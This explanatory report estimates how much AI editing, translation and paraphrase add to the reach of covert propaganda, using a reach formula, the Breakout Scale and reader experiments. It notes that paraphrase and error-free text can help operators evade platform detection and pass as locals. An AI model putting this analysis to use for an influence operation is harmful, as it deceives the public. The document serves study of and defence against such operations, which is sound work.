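# How much AI editing and translation add to the reach of existing propaganda

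## Polishing versus generating, and how added reach is measured

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its operators need text that a target audience will read, often in a language other than their own. Operators can use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to generate new text from a topic or to polish a message they already have, whether they wrote it or copied it. Polishing means correcting, translating or rewording the message.

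Polishing suits people who already have a working routine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is a takedown report, a public account of the users a company removed for abuse. Its investigators mostly saw actors adding AI to existing workflows, not building new ones around it. Such operators would have published something without the model, so the reach that polishing adds is the difference between the audience they got and the audience they would have had without it.

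### From proofreading to generation

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) proposes a scale for academic authors to declare the AI help they received. One part grades the purpose of that help, from linguistic correction, to transformation of existing text (translation, paraphrase, adaptation), to generation of new text, to help with the ideas themselves. Polishing covers correction and transformation. Experimenters draw a similar line. For *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a study of how well detectors handle polished writing, researchers told a model to edit each text to a set degree without changing its meaning.

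An invented post about an invented country, Varenia, shows what each kind of help does to a text. The operator writes poor English.

| Kind of help | The post | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Government of Varenia spend 40 millions on new port when hospitals has no heating. Who is profit from this? Not the peoples. | |
| Proofreading | The government of Varenia spends 40 million on a new port when hospitals have no heating. Who profits from this? Not the people. | The errors disappear |
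| Rewriting | Varenia has 40 million for a new port and nothing to heat its hospitals. Somebody profits from that. It isn't the people. | Tone and rhythm |
| Translation | El Gobierno de Varenia gasta 40 millones en un puerto nuevo mientras los hospitales no tienen calefacción. ¿Quién gana con esto? El pueblo no. | The possible audience |
| Paraphrase | (a) Cold wards, brand-new port: Varenia's 40 million went to the wrong place. (b) Forty million for a port while patients in Varenia freeze. Who gains? | One post becomes several |
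| New format | Varenia's government will spend 40 million on a new port this year although several hospitals remain without heating, according to local residents. | A post becomes a news report |
| Generation, from the topic "government waste" | Nine hours in the emergency room with my mother last night. The ministry's new lobby has marble floors. Don't tell me there's no money. | The model supplies the claim, the narrator and the details |

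Proofreading doesn't change the claim. Rewriting changes it slightly, because the operator's question about who profits becomes a claim that somebody does. The news report changes it more by adding a date and a source, "local residents", that the operator never mentioned. A short post rarely has enough material for an article, so changing the format tends to involve generating some new content.

Polishing differs from generation in where the message came from, which a count of changed words does not show. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used an "edit ratio", which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited text, divided by the length of the longer text. They gave untouched human text a ratio of 0 and fully generated text a ratio of 1. By this measure the proofread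 Varenia post scores about 0.35 (eight changes in 23 words) and the Spanish version scores close to 1, although both keep the original message. Shan, Lee and Hao also found that editing and generation leave different statistical traces in the text, and concluded that researchers should not treat editing as a weak form of generation.

Real operators mix polishing and generating. One cluster of ChatGPT accounts in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) both translated and generated posts for Rybar, a Russian network active on Telegram and X. The Chinese-origin accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) were closer to pure generation. They wrote their instructions in Chinese and asked for social media posts in English and Chinese. To a reader, the finished posts can look just like translations, but the model wrote them from the operator's instructions.

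### Marginal uplift and the choice of baseline

The baseline is what the same operator would have done without the AI help in question, and marginal uplift is the difference between the result with AI and that baseline. The idea comes from risk assessment, where the usual term is marginal risk. In its best-known application to AI misuse, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much danger openly downloadable models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. In their six-step framework, an analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without the models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions. When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found gaps in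 six, including one on disinformation that offered no evidence of marginal risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open models still do not compare them systematically with such baselines.

The baseline for polishing is usually the readable text that operators could get long before LLMs, rather than a raw, error-ridden post. Free machine translation produced understandable but stiff text. Native writers produced fluent, idiomatic text, but they had to be paid and might reveal the operation. Copying from a newspaper or a real user's post was free and produced fluent text, but it worked only if someone had already made the operator's point.

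The value of the same AI help varies greatly with what the operator would have done without it. An operator who would have posted the raw Varenia text gains a clean one, while one who would have used a free translator gains a few smoother phrases. An operator who would have hired a competent native writer saves the fee, but readers see no improvement. Someone who would have copied a fluent paragraph has no errors to correct and benefits instead from paraphrasing, which makes the copy harder to match with its source. The sensible baseline is the best alternative the operator could have afforded, which will differ between a state agency and a two-person outfit.

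A separate choice is how much AI the baseline includes. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI systems with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. For polishing, the first is best read as excluding LLMs but keeping spell-checkers and older machine translation, which operators had anyway. The second is the next-best model, which an operator would turn to if a company closed their account.

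The two measures can give opposite results for the same event. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but status reports the user later asked it to edit suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. Measured against the next-best option, ChatGPT's refusal seems to have made little difference to whether the operation happened. LLMs as a group may have contributed more, since the same user described a wider effort that ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines.

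Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list other baselines in use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and a company's own previous model. They warn that if every developer uses the competitor baseline, comparing its new model with the latest rival, each step looks small while the total risk climbs. The no-LLM baseline is the right one for estimating how many more people polished propaganda reaches because AI exists. The next-best baseline shows only whether one company's ban or refusal reduces the audience.

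Neither baseline can be observed directly, because nobody sees the posts an operator would have written without the tool. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) handles the same problem by first estimating the case without LLMs from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, then adding the effect of LLMs. For influence operations, the nearest equivalent is the record of operations from before LLMs were common. That record is an imperfect guide because platforms have since changed their ranking and moderation.

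### A formula for reach

Reach is the number of real people who see the material. Four factors give a rough account of it:

**reach = N × A × S × (1 + F)**

N is the number of items published, A is the average audience of the account or outlet that carries them, S is the share of possible views that an item gets before removal, and F is the number of further views that each direct view leads to when readers share the item. N × A is the number of views there would be if every follower saw every item. Multiplying by S gives the direct views that actually happen, and multiplying by 1 + F adds the views that come from sharing.

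Uplift follows as a ratio:

**uplift = (reach with AI ÷ baseline reach) − 1**

A value of 0 means that AI changed nothing, and 0.5 means half as much reach again. The value can be negative, for instance if AI polishing leaves a trace that helps a platform remove the posts sooner. Because the formula is a product, one can compare the factors one at a time. With the subscript 1 for the AI case and 0 for the baseline,

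**1 + uplift = (N₁/N₀) × (A₁/A₀) × (S₁/S₀) × ((1 + F₁)/(1 + F₀))**

and any factor that AI leaves alone becomes 1 and drops out. Sharing behaves a little differently from the rest. Doubling N doubles reach, but if hardly anyone shares the posts, F is close to zero and doubling it changes almost nothing.

Each kind of polishing acts on the formula at a different point:

- **Proofreading and rewriting** could raise F, if readers share clean text more readily, and S, if moderators rely on language mistakes to spot foreign accounts. They do little to N beyond saving the operator some time.
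- **Translation** raises N, since one item becomes an item in each language. It adds readers only where the operator has an account or outlet with an audience in that language. A flawless Spanish post on an account with no Spanish-speaking followers has an A of about zero.
- **Paraphrase** raises N, and possibly S, because platforms find identical posts more easily than varied ones.
- **A new format** is the main way for polishing to change A. A post stays on the operator's accounts, while an article might get into a news outlet that has readers of its own.

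Generation mainly affects N, because it can supply messages where the operator had none, whereas polishing needs an existing message. None of these forms of help gives an account more followers by itself, and an account's popularity can strongly affect reach. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, posts from the same AI-written batch drew anywhere from tens of thousands of views to almost none, and the investigators attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

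The formula counts views, so a person who sees three paraphrases of one post is counted three times, which makes paraphrasing look more valuable than it is. Fake followers inflate A unless an analyst removes them. The factors also affect one another, since an account that suddenly posts ten times as much may lose followers or attract a moderator's attention. A calculation that raises N and holds everything else fixed will therefore usually overstate the gain.

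Ratios can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing added risk in absolute terms because, for example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, an operation that doubles its reach from 40 views to 80 has an uplift of 1, the same as one that goes from 400,000 to 800,000. Uplift should therefore be reported with the number of added views. For an operator who would have published nothing without AI, baseline reach is zero and the ratio is undefined, so only the number of added views can be reported.

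### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders rarely have all four factors. They can often see where a story travelled, and a widely used rating builds on that. In 2020 the investigator Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorted influence operations into six categories according to how far they spread beyond the place where they started:

1. **Category One:** the operation stays within one community on one platform. The Varenia post circulates in a single Facebook group of people who already oppose the port.
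2. **Category Two:** it spreads either through one community on several platforms or through several communities on one platform. The port's opponents now share it on Telegram as well, or it crosses into a Facebook group for nurses.
3. **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. **Category Four:** it leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it. A national newspaper runs the claim about the hospitals.
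5. **Category Five:** high-profile people such as celebrities or political candidates repeat it.
6. **Category Six:** it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Nimmo wanted a scale based on data that others can observe and check from the moment of posting, because researchers seldom know what an operation is trying to achieve. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) points out that the scale also avoids having to measure any change in the audience's behaviour. In the formula, the step from Category Three to Four is a jump in A, because the item gains an outlet's readers. Category Six is an exception, because a call for violence is enough to qualify and an operation could reach it with a small audience.

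The categories rank operations without counting the people they reach. A post that half a million members of one community see on one platform is Category One, while a post that a few hundred people see across three platforms and several communities is Category Three. Most of the gains one might expect from polishing, such as 30% more views in the same groups, would not change an operation's category. An unchanged rating is therefore weak evidence that AI added nothing, but decent evidence that AI did not help the operation reach a new kind of audience.

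*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that seek virality but fails to capture those that do not need wide exposure. Its example is an influence-for-hire service that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, which used fake personas to promote clients' narratives. Anthropic called for new measures centred on relationship building and community integration. An operator who befriended forty people in a forum would score One, even if the operation was succeeding.

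### Reach, persuasiveness and cost

Reach is how many people see a text. Persuasiveness is how much reading it changes their agreement with its claim, and cost is what the operator spends to produce it. Public debate about AI propaganda confuses the three, often within a single sentence.

Propaganda can spread widely while persuading few people, and for some operators that is enough. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who followed 11 invented stories of luxury purchases by President Zelenskyy. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had planted the stories and used social media influencers to spread them. In the week after each story appeared, it made up on average about 8% of all posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy. Linvill thinks the campaign aimed to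 change what people talk about and did not need to change what they think. The 8% figure measures the share of posts, not how many people read or believed the stories.

A separate literature studies persuasiveness, mostly through experiments in which researchers show the text to every participant. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises that report as finding measurable belief change in such settings but little evidence so far of manipulation at scale. These findings are compatible because the experiments fix reach at 100%, while reach outside the laboratory may be close to zero.

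Cost is the easiest of the three to document and the easiest to mistake for the others. An investigator at the detection firm Alethea told Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI is lowering the "cost of entry" enough for many more firms to sell influence services. That claim concerns the number of operators. The headline of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The Soviet Union spent billions infiltrating the West* (2026), compares those billions with a $20 AI subscription, but a comparison of budgets doesn't show anything about audiences. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026) distinguishes AI's ability to raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns from those campaigns' influence on public opinion, which she treats as an open question.

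Savings increase reach if the operator spends them on something that changes a factor in the formula, such as more items or a bigger account to carry them. An operator who publishes the same twenty posts to the same followers at a tenth of the price gains no reach.

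## How readers judge text with language errors

Proofreading can win an operator more readers only if language errors were putting readers off. People believe that errors matter to them. In *Real or Fake?* (2019), researchers surveyed about 270 people on how often they used various clues to decide whether to trust a social media post. Grammar ranked highest, averaging 4.08 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), slightly ahead of a trustworthy sender. But people often misjudge what sways them. A better test is to show the same text to different people, with and without errors, and compare how they rate it.

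### Errors in news articles

The American communication researchers Alyssa Appelman and Mike Schmierbach asked volunteers to read and rate news stories, some of which contained grammatical errors. According to NewsLab's *How grammatical errors affect perceptions of news articles*, errors can lower a story's perceived quality and credibility, but the effect depends on how many there are. According to Gramacho, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *If You Make a Mistake, Fix It*, it took 30 errors rather than 10 to lower the ratings, and readers' own knowledge of grammar also played a part. In an earlier, smaller experiment by Appelman and Paul Bolls, people who read a clean version finished sooner, found it more credible and remembered more of it than people who read a version with only ten errors.

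Gramacho and colleagues then ran their own test on 1,648 Brazilians. Everyone read a short text about who should have the yellow fever vaccine, presented either as an article on G1, a large Brazilian news portal, or as an anonymous WhatsApp message. Some versions had no grammatical errors, while others had minor or major ones in about seven places. Readers rated how accurate, authentic and believable the text was on a scale from 1 to 7.

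Overall, even the major errors made no measurable difference to ratings. The outlet explained about 2.5% of the variation in ratings, and the version of the text explained 0.2%. The only significant gap among the G1 versions was between the one with major errors (5.83) and one labelled "corrected" (6.27), and it came from readers with higher education. The version with major errors did not differ significantly from the plain, error-free article. The test is limited because nearly everyone in Brazil already supported the vaccine, and because the researchers did not check whether readers had noticed the mistakes.

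These experimenters added the errors themselves. The American Press Institute's *The value of copy editing* describes a study by Fred Vultee of Wayne State University that used eight real news articles, which were poorly edited when he received them. He compared readers' ratings of the articles before and after proper editing. Editing raised all four ratings, which covered professionalism, organisation, writing and value. The Journalist's Resource adds that men valued the edited and unedited articles about equally, while women valued the unedited ones significantly less. Copy editors also cut, reorder and clarify, so Vultee's result is better evidence about rewriting than about proofreading. It suggests that readers may notice clumsy writing even where they overlook a wrong verb ending.

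### Errors in posts and reviews

Readers most clearly penalize language errors in short, informal texts. Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, showed 301 British adults posts of 70 to 100 words about multiple sclerosis, written in the style of a health forum. Each post had four versions, and nobody saw the same post twice. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about spelling. On a 100-point scale, five misspellings lowered a post's trustworthiness by 8.86 points, five words or phrases in capitals lowered it by 6.41, and both together lowered it by 14.33, a moderate effect. Differences in content had a larger effect, separating the most and least trusted posts by about 27 points.

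A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (2022), found that the penalty keeps growing after the first one or two errors. Among 100 readers, two misspellings lowered scores by 5.91 points and five lowered them by 13.55, or nearly three points per error. The penalty probably stops growing at some point. The paper cites a study of recruiters reading job applications, in which ten spelling errors did no more harm than five. The raw Varenia post has a far higher density of errors than the forum posts, so multiplying its number of errors by three points would not give a reliable estimate of its penalty.

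Other experiments measured what readers thought of the writer. *Do Grammatical Errors in Social Media Posts Affect the Perception of Authors'* (Benge, Jiang and Fogarty, 2021), a course project at Berkeley, analysed answers from 209 people who read social media posts. Misspellings based on how a word sounds lowered the author's perceived intelligence by 1.14 points out of 7, and typos lowered it by 0.56. *The Effect of Types of Language Mistakes on the Persuasiveness* (2024), the experiment closest to political posting, randomly assigned 325 people to read one of six versions of a Facebook post that differed only in their mistakes. Errors worsened readers' opinion of the writer and indirectly made them less willing to accept the writer's claims.

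In *To Err is Human?*, Cox, Cox and Cox (2017) showed 272 American adults a review of an invented stomach medicine with keyboard slips, phonetic misspellings or no errors. Across the whole group, errors had no significant effect on how trustworthy the reviewer seemed. People who generally trusted others did react to the type of error, rating a reviewer who made keyboard slips about 0.8 of a standard deviation less trustworthy than one who misspelled words phonetically. People with little trust in others barely reacted. If the audience for a conspiracy story tends to distrust strangers, correct spelling may gain the operator very little.

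Reach depends on sharing, but these researchers mostly measured trust. Gramacho and colleagues came closest to measuring sharing when they asked how likely readers were to advise friends and family about the vaccine, and errors did not change the answers. The University of Michigan's *Why grammar mistakes in a short email could make some people* gives some evidence about real behaviour. It mentions that online loan requests with spelling errors had worse funding outcomes. However, borrowers who misspell words may differ from other borrowers in ways that lenders can also see, so the errors may not have caused the worse outcomes.

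Witchel and colleagues used misspellings such as "pisitive" and "theere", which any spell-checker would catch, so most of that nine-point penalty was avoidable without AI and does not count as marginal uplift. Beyond fixing spelling, an LLM can correct grammar and make phrasing more natural, but the evidence that readers reward those changes is weaker. Grammatical errors had no overall effect in the Brazilian study, and Appelman and Schmierbach found an effect only when there were a great many. The best evidence that better phrasing helps comes from Vultee, but that study compared edited articles with rough newsroom copy, not with the output of a free translator.

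### Why errors lower trust

Researchers have three main explanations for why errors lower trust. Errors may make the writer seem careless or ignorant, make the writer seem foreign, or make the text harder to read. The third explanation rests on processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. Text that is easy to read tends to feel truer.

The data best support the idea that readers judge the writer. In the Facebook experiment, readers attributed keyboard slips to haste and thought the writer rash. They attributed misspellings to poor ability and thought the writer less intelligent. In the study by Cox and colleagues, trusting readers rated a reviewer with keyboard slips at 4.10 on a seven-point carelessness scale, compared with 3.04 for a reviewer who made no errors.

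Some evidence also supports processing fluency. *Grammar and Cognitive Processing of News Articles* (Appelman, 2009) found that errors were associated with more mental effort, poorer memory of the article and lower credibility. Distraction could produce the same pattern. In the 2017 newspaper column *Sweat the small stuff*, a journalism teacher describes losing track of the content after noticing a mistake. But reading difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because readers judge the same errors differently depending on what they believe about the writer. Cox and colleagues describe one experiment in which people were more tolerant of errors in an email when they thought the sender came from another culture and was writing in a second language, and another in which people were more tolerant if the message appeared to come from a smartphone.

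Foreignness may have helped the writer in the email experiment because it was an honest excuse for mistakes. An operator who poses as a local has no such excuse. If a supposed Varenian nurse asks, "Who is profit from this?", readers may doubt that the nurse is from Varenia. The mistake is then an error cue, a slip that leads someone to question where a text comes from. The experiments on posts and reviews mostly used slips that native writers make, so they measure the penalty for seeming careless better than the penalty for seeming foreign. The most important question for covert foreign propaganda is therefore still open: how much do readers penalize a supposed local who sounds foreign? The penalty could be much larger than nine points, because the mistake would discredit the whole account and not just one post. It could also be small, if readers scroll past too quickly to notice.

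### When flawless text looks wrong

Removing every error from propaganda may not be ideal, because real people make errors. *Grammar, spelling error rates persist in digital news* (2017) found that basic mistakes persist even in professional news and that their link with credibility is "not so straightforward". *Credibility-based Fake News Detection* (2019) found slightly fewer typos in fake news than in true news, on average 0.19 per word against 0.22, although its researchers had expected more. The count was crude because it treated any word missing from a dictionary list as a typo, which must have included many names. Still, the result doesn't support the common advice to spot fake news by its bad grammar. *Sweat the small stuff* gives two more reasons to doubt that advice: readers of fake news may know no more grammar than its writers, and newspapers have been cutting their copy editors.

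A rough style even helps in some places. Cox and colleagues point out that people like online reviews partly because ordinary customers write them rather than professionals. Queen and Boland (2015), in *I think your going to like me*, put errors in emails answering an advertisement for a housemate. Typos and grammatical errors both lowered ratings of the writing, but only the grammatical errors made readers like the writer less as a possible housemate. The effects were milder among people who texted or used Facebook a lot, who are also the people most likely to see an operator's posts.

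LLMs have given readers a new reason to distrust perfect prose, since a machine may have written it. For *Beauty Is Human* (2026), researchers asked people whether poems and images came from a person or an AI, and why. One reader took "a few grammatical errors" as a sign of a human poet, and another thought a poem "too perfect for a human", but a third judged a poem "too perfect to be AI". The students in *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) also disagreed, and one described AI writing as having both "extremely formal" grammar and many grammatical errors. They agreed more about tone, describing AI text as neutral, unemotional and short of opinions. They also relied heavily on context, and what looked like AI in one setting did not in another.

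These ideas do not make people good at spotting AI text. The standard study is by Maurice Jakesch, Jeff Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023). *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that across its six experiments, 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions like those in online profiles and were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. Jakesch and colleagues also found that a model can exploit readers' rules of thumb to produce text they consider more human than human writing. Later work has mostly agreed. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of several kinds of AI content and found that 17 did not show with confidence that people do better than chance. The others put accuracy between 54% and 78%.

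Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to an influence operation, in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. In spring 2024 they gave 2,340 British readers false election stories, account profiles, posts and replies, half written by people and half by one of 13 models. Readers judged the text of nine models to be human-written more than half the time, with Llama 3 the highest at 62%. Most models did best in short reactions and replies. Newer models should be mistaken for human writers at least as easily.

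*Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises research finding that people who write with LLMs every day can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and point to the features that gave it away. As more people use LLMs, more readers may recognise the style. A propaganda operator could try to hide it, but the gain seems small. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), readers compared 1,999 pairs of texts and chose the one by a writer who had been warned about AI detection as more human 54.13% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

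This applies more to generated text than to lightly polished text. Most of the features the students associated with AI were matters of tone, such as a lack of opinion or feeling. Proofreading keeps the operator's anger, but a heavy rewrite can remove it. The proofread Varenia post still ends "Not the people", which sounds like someone with a grievance. Most readers are bad at guessing which posts used AI, so they also suspect human writers, and an operator whose post looks too clean is often no worse off than a neighbour who writes carefully.

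### Where an error matters most

Format affects both the number of errors and what readers expect. At the same error rate, a 600-word article has twelve times as many errors as a 50-word comment, and readers hold articles to a higher standard. In the Brazilian experiment, errors in the WhatsApp message had no effect, perhaps because readers already expected little of it. The forum posts that Witchel and colleagues used were also short and informal, but errors made readers trust them less. Those posts gave medical advice to readers who knew nothing about the disease and had little except the writing to judge by. Trust matters much less for a comment that only expresses annoyance about a port.

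Language errors can do the most damage to a fake institution's website, because people believe a fake ministry or research institute only if it looks like a competent organisation. Cox and colleagues cite a large study of website credibility that concluded that even a single typo does damage, and another in which spelling errors lowered the perceived quality of an online shop. Gramacho and colleagues' figures fit this. The text with the "corrected" label scored 13% higher on G1 than on WhatsApp, but the text with major errors scored only 2% higher. Errors may therefore remove most of the advantage of a respected name. The evidence for this interaction is borderline (p = 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off), and G1 is a real outlet that readers knew, so an invented institute could fare worse.

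Whether readers already agree with a text probably matters as much as its format, though these experiments mostly excluded that effect. Witchel and colleagues chose a subject on which readers had no opinion, because errors would then have the most influence. They expected readers' existing views to change the result but did not test this. Gramacho and colleagues raise the same question about political topics. The 2022 follow-up notes that some patients who use health forums say spelling does not matter to them if the writer genuinely cares, and supporters of a cause may be similarly generous. Opponents would reject the message even in perfect prose. Proofreading is therefore most likely to win over readers without a settled view. In the Varenia example, the Facebook group that already opposes the port would probably share the post despite its errors. Correct grammar would matter more in the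 nurses' group, where most people had never thought about the port.

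## Whether AI editing makes text more persuasive

Most experiments on language errors measured how much readers trusted a text. Readers can trust a writer and still reject the writer's claims, so these experiments leave open whether a cleaner text would change more minds. The best starting point is a survey that used real covert propaganda, with its typos left in.

### Russian and Iranian articles against GPT-3

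Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, used six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three new articles on each topic. They gave the model one or two sentences from the original that made its main point, and three propaganda articles on unrelated topics to show the style and length. They also summarized each original in a plain statement, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border.

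In a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults, each person rated their agreement with statements on four of six topics without reading anything about them, then read an article on each of the other two and rated the statements about those topics.

| What people had read | Share who agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
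| GPT-3's articles, minus two that never made the intended claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3's best article on each topic, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

The researchers edited the prompt to imitate the help of a fluent English speaker, correcting the example articles and replacing the propagandist's sentences with their own clear statement of the claim. Either this editing or discarding the two stray articles was enough to make the difference between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda statistically insignificant. The 52.7% figure is less reliable because the "best" articles were those that persuaded the most respondents. Choosing them after seeing the results partly rewards luck, and an operator would have to guess which articles were most persuasive or run a survey.

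Here the model wrote the articles, and people corrected its instructions and selected from its output, which is the reverse of polishing. The survey did not test the original articles after correction by an LLM, but its results give some indication of how much such correction could add. The originals contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of respondents thought them well written, yet they nearly doubled agreement. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on writing style and credibility but persuaded slightly fewer people. Removing the two articles that missed the point closed about half of that gap, so part of it came from what the articles claimed rather than how they were written.

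The originals therefore left limited room for improvement. About half of their readers remained unconvinced, but even the best GPT-3 articles won over only 5.3 more people per hundred. Newer models might do better. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 4,955 Americans against messages from professional political consultants about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. GPT-4's ordinary messages moved opinion 2 to 3 points further on a 100-point scale. But across many such comparisons, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between LLMs and people.

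Some of the larger claims about AI persuasion concern chatbots, which are a poor guide to AI-edited posts because a post on Facebook can't answer its readers' objections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with 30- to 60-second campaign videos among 5,267 people and found no consistent advantage for the chatbot. In an experiment from August 2025, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer chatbots moved opinion on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over a seven-turn conversation.

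### Job applications and complaints

Two sets of studies outside politics are closer to polishing, because people supplied the message and software improved its wording. The first measured real hiring decisions. In June and July 2021, an online job market gave a random half of 480,948 new jobseekers a tool that underlined mistakes in their profile, which serves as their CV, and suggested corrections to spelling, grammar, word choice and style. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, followed the 194,700 jobseekers whom the platform approved and who had written something in their profile.

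Within a month, employers had hired about 3.1% of jobseekers without the tool and 3.3% of those with it, a relative gain of 8% (margin 3% to 13%). That is one extra hire for every 400 or so jobseekers. The tool did not make CVs longer, and its users did not apply for more jobs, so the gain came from how employers responded to the text. Spelling improved mainly among the weaker half of spellers.

Over 80% of these jobseekers lived outside the main English-speaking countries, so they are a reasonable stand-in for operators who write in a second language. Their spelling improved more than that of jobseekers in English-speaking countries, but their chances of being hired did not rise more. The difference in hiring gains was too small to measure reliably, but it suggests that correct spelling was not the only reason for the gain. The tool was a grammar and style checker from before ChatGPT. Operators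 could have used one like it in 2021, so its benefits are part of the baseline, not the uplift from LLMs.

The second body of work does concern LLMs. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes complaints about banks and lenders with the companies' responses. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran a detector on 1,134,512 of these complaints. The share that was almost certainly AI-written or AI-assisted rose from near zero before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. Companies offered some relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, for 49.3% of these complaints and 39.9% of those that people had probably written alone.

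People who use an LLM may differ from those who don't, so the raw gap can't be taken as the tool's effect. An earlier analysis of a shorter period, Shin and Kim (2023), *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment*, found a much wider gap, 56.3% against 36.5%. To isolate the effect, Shin and colleagues used differences between postal areas in internet access and in the share of residents who speak another language at home. Both predict LLM use, and neither predicted relief before ChatGPT. They estimated that LLM use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. This estimate covers both editing and generation, because a detector can't distinguish a consumer's draft corrected by an LLM from a complaint written entirely by one.

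In their experiments, ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Raters scored the edited versions 1 to 1.8 points higher on seven-point scales for these qualities. Other participants, acting as complaint handlers, rated how likely they were to offer compensation, also on a seven-point scale. Editing raised this rating by 0.31 points among 301 members of the public and by 0.32 points among 303 people who had worked in finance.

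That is a sizeable effect for wording alone. In a pilot study that used the same scale, complaints that had won money in real life scored only 0.53 higher than complaints that had not. But the edited versions were also longer, and the gain fell to 0.17 in a third experiment with new complaints and edited versions of equal length.

Shin and Kim suggest a reason why an LLM might help even a writer who asks it to improve the wrong quality. Someone filing a complaint may want a professional tone when the reader cares about clarity. ChatGPT tends to improve several qualities at once, so it is likely to improve one that the reader values. Shin and Kim call this linguistic feature alignment.

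These results apply only partly to propaganda. A complaint handler has to read the complaint, and an employer with a vacancy has a reason to read CVs. Both are looking for information that clear writing makes easier to find, such as what went wrong with an account or what an applicant can do. Van Inwegen and colleagues found that employers were no less satisfied with workers who had used the tool, and took this as a sign that better writing had revealed ability rather than faked it. Someone scrolling past a post about a port isn't looking for anything in particular and has no decision to make. ChatGPT also made complaints more coherent and professional, which suits an office better than a Facebook group, where a complaint about cold hospitals written that way might sound like a press release.

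### Political messages

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on political writing. Each participant, a British adult, rated how far they agreed with a proposition on an issue such as immigration or climate policy, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph. When given the full paragraph, the model was told to "improve" or "rewrite" it at the same length. Participants could change the result until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time.

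About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On average, AI-assisted paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale, 9.5 points clearer and 7.8 points more confident. Their writers also seemed more extreme, by 4.5 points, but less angry, by 3.7. How much readers' impressions changed depended on what the model had to work with:

| What the writer gave the model | Average change across 20 reader ratings (0–100 scales) |
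|---|---|
| Only an agreement score | 10.5 |
| Reasons as bullet points | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

In a separate experiment, another 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinion 1.41 points further than the same writers' own paragraphs. The researchers had chosen half of the paragraph pairs because AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, and half because it had changed them very little. AI assistance added 2.87 points in the first group and had no measurable effect in the second.

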